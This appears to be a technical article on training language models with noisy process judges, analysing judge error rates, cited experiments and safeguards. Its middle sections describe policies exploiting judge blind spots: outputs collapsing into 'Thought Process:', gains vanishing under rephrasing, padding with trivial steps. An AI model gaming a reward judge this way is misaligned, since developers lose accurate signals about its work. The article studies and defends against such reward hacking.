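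When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with a rule that penalised a step only if every critique flagged it, increasing the number of critiques from two to four to eight raised the general reasoning score from 33.2 to 34.1 to 35.0. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate judgements. But this rule also penalises fewer steps as critiques are added, so part of the gain may come from weaker punishment overall. For example, a bad step that each critique catches 80% of the time has a 64% chance of being penalised with two critiques and only a 17% chance with eight.

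### Why training tolerates random errors

Unlike a ranking, which is either right or wrong, a training update only has to push the model in the right direction on average. Rad and colleagues show how strongly updates push in that direction when a noisy judge gives each whole answer a reward of 1 or 0.

A good answer earns 1 with probability p₊, and a bad one earns 1 with probability 1 − p₋. Their average rewards therefore differ by p₊ − (1 − p₋) = J. To get advantages, the system subtracts the same mean from every reward and divides by the same standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the difference, and dividing by σ gives

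average advantage of good answers − average advantage of bad answers = J/σ.

If a share b of the answers is bad, a share q = p₊ − bJ earns a reward of 1, and σ = √(q(1 − q)). With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the judge with p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.6 has q = 0.6, σ = 0.49 and a gap of 0.82, compared with a gap of 2 for a perfect judge. The formula is exact for very large groups, but in a group of eight the mean and σ also vary by chance.

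We can extend the calculation to a reward equal to the share of "good" votes. The difference in average reward is still J, but the variance becomes

σ² = b(1 − b)J² + [(1 − b)p₊(1 − p₊) + b p₋(1 − p₋)]/m.

The first part comes from the real difference between good and bad answers, and the second is voting noise. For the same judge, the gap rises from 0.82 with one vote to 1.22 with three and 1.60 with nine, and approaches 2 as votes accumulate. More votes therefore speed up learning, with diminishing returns. The direction of learning depends only on the sign of J, not on the number of votes.

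Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". In their model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect judge, though J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many updates. The delay can grow late in training, when the share of bad answers after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the judge never rejects a good answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Because training runs are finite, a slower rate can still mean a worse final model.

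Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise hurts training of a fixed length. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded each program by the share of unit tests it passed. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts at one problem, which made the best attempts look worst. This gives J = 1 − 2p.

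Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on separate problems. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of this with up to 20% noise, fell by 2.0 points with 30% noise, where J is only 0.4, and fell substantially with 40% noise. The uncertainty is large because there were only 90 test problems and three to six training runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

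The pattern of errors also mattered. At 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, reversing individual attempts 0.864 and reversing individual test results 0.854. Most of these comparisons had only two runs. A reversed group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the other groups outweigh it. Independent errors instead disrupt the order of attempts within every group. Repeated votes would reduce these independent errors.

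The theory and these experiments concern rewards for whole answers. With step votes, J may be positive for the quality of each step even if better steps do little to improve the final result. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit errors that persisted.

### When training finds the judge's blind spots

The value of p₋ depends on which errors the policy makes. In the earlier example, the judge passes good steps 80% of the time, and catches half of the bad steps with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.15. Its J is 0.35, so training should improve the policy at first. But the policy mainly unlearns the errors that the judge usually catches. Once only the other errors remain, p₋ is 0.15 and J is −0.05, although the judge hasn't changed.

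A simple model shows how this could happen. It starts with 50% good steps, 25% easy errors and 25% hard errors. Each round of training multiplies each share by the judge's pass rate for that kind of step, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After one round, 64% of the steps are good and only 2% are easy errors. But the judge passes hard errors slightly more often than good steps, so the share of good steps then falls to 52% after ten rounds and 37% after twenty.

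Using more votes increases the advantage of hard errors over good steps. If half of the steps are good and half are hard errors, the errors' average advantage is 0.13 with one vote, 0.23 with three and 1.10 with 100. This happens because the judge scores these errors slightly higher than good steps, and extra votes reduce the noise that obscures the difference.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in training rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall it or cause a collapse. In one study it describes, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, a policy trained against a process reward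 model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased.

Direct measurements of p₋ during training are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose p₋ fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger, but that comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning. Plesner and colleagues provide indirect evidence from training. When they used a 4-billion-parameter model instead of unit tests to judge programs, the policy's score on unit tests for separate problems peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and barely fell. Each result comes from one run, and the reward and the unit-test score were measured on different problems, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of the judge's errors.

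Training on votes can also make a policy worse even when the judge makes no errors. Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a flagged step from 1 to 5 while keeping the reward for a right answer at 2. Qwen2.5-1.5B then learned to write long solutions made of simple, correct steps, which even a perfect judge would have passed. Its average reward rose, but it reached fewer right answers. It scored 16.6 on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, compared with 23.9 under the lighter penalty.

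*RLAnything* may be less prone to this problem because it compares only steps at the same position, so adding easy steps doesn't by itself raise the advantage of the others. That could be one reason its result in the text game fell by less than a point with λ = 4. But the runs also differed in their tasks, judges and lengths of training.

### Keeping the reward on course

One safeguard is to give the outcome enough weight that the votes can't outweigh it. *RLAnything* does this with λ = 1, and *CAPO* does it with a penalty smaller than the reward for a right answer. If the votes miss an error that makes the task fail, the failure then lowers the reward by more than the favourable votes can raise it. The protection is weaker when all attempts at a task have the same outcome, because the votes alone then determine the advantages. This safeguard also requires a reliable check of the outcome,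 which many tasks lack.

Training on votes alone can work. In *RLAnything*, on computer tasks with hand-written outcome checks, a policy trained only on the trained judge's votes did better than one trained only on outcomes. The judge had already learned from outcomes, so they still influenced the policy indirectly.

A second safeguard is to keep training the judge. In *RLAnything*, the judge's accuracy at predicting outcomes rose from 55.2% to 60.4% for computer use and from 59.6% to 62.5% in the text game. However, the paper describes the test trajectories as coming from the original policies. The results therefore show that the judge got better at judging those policies, but not that it learned to catch the trained policy's new errors.

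The judge also gets the least training signal on the errors it misses most often, because a step gives no signal when all the votes agree. If the judge passes a certain error 95% of the time, three votes will all be "good" in 86% of cases. With 16 votes, this falls to 44%, so extra votes may be more useful for training the judge than for training the policy.

Developers can also search for phrases that fool the judge and retrain it to reject them. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

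The third safeguard is to measure p₊ and p₋ again on the policy's latest outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. For a judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, labelling 100 good steps and 100 bad ones is enough to estimate J to within about 0.12. This takes more labelling as the policy improves. When only 5% of its steps are bad, people have to label about 2,000 steps to find 100 bad ones.

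Where outcomes are available, they can warn of a fall in p₋ with less work. When an attempt fails even though every step passes, either the judge missed an error or no single step explains the failure. If such attempts make up a growing share of failures, p₋ may be falling. Labelling steps from those attempts first is a quick way to find out which errors the judge is missing.
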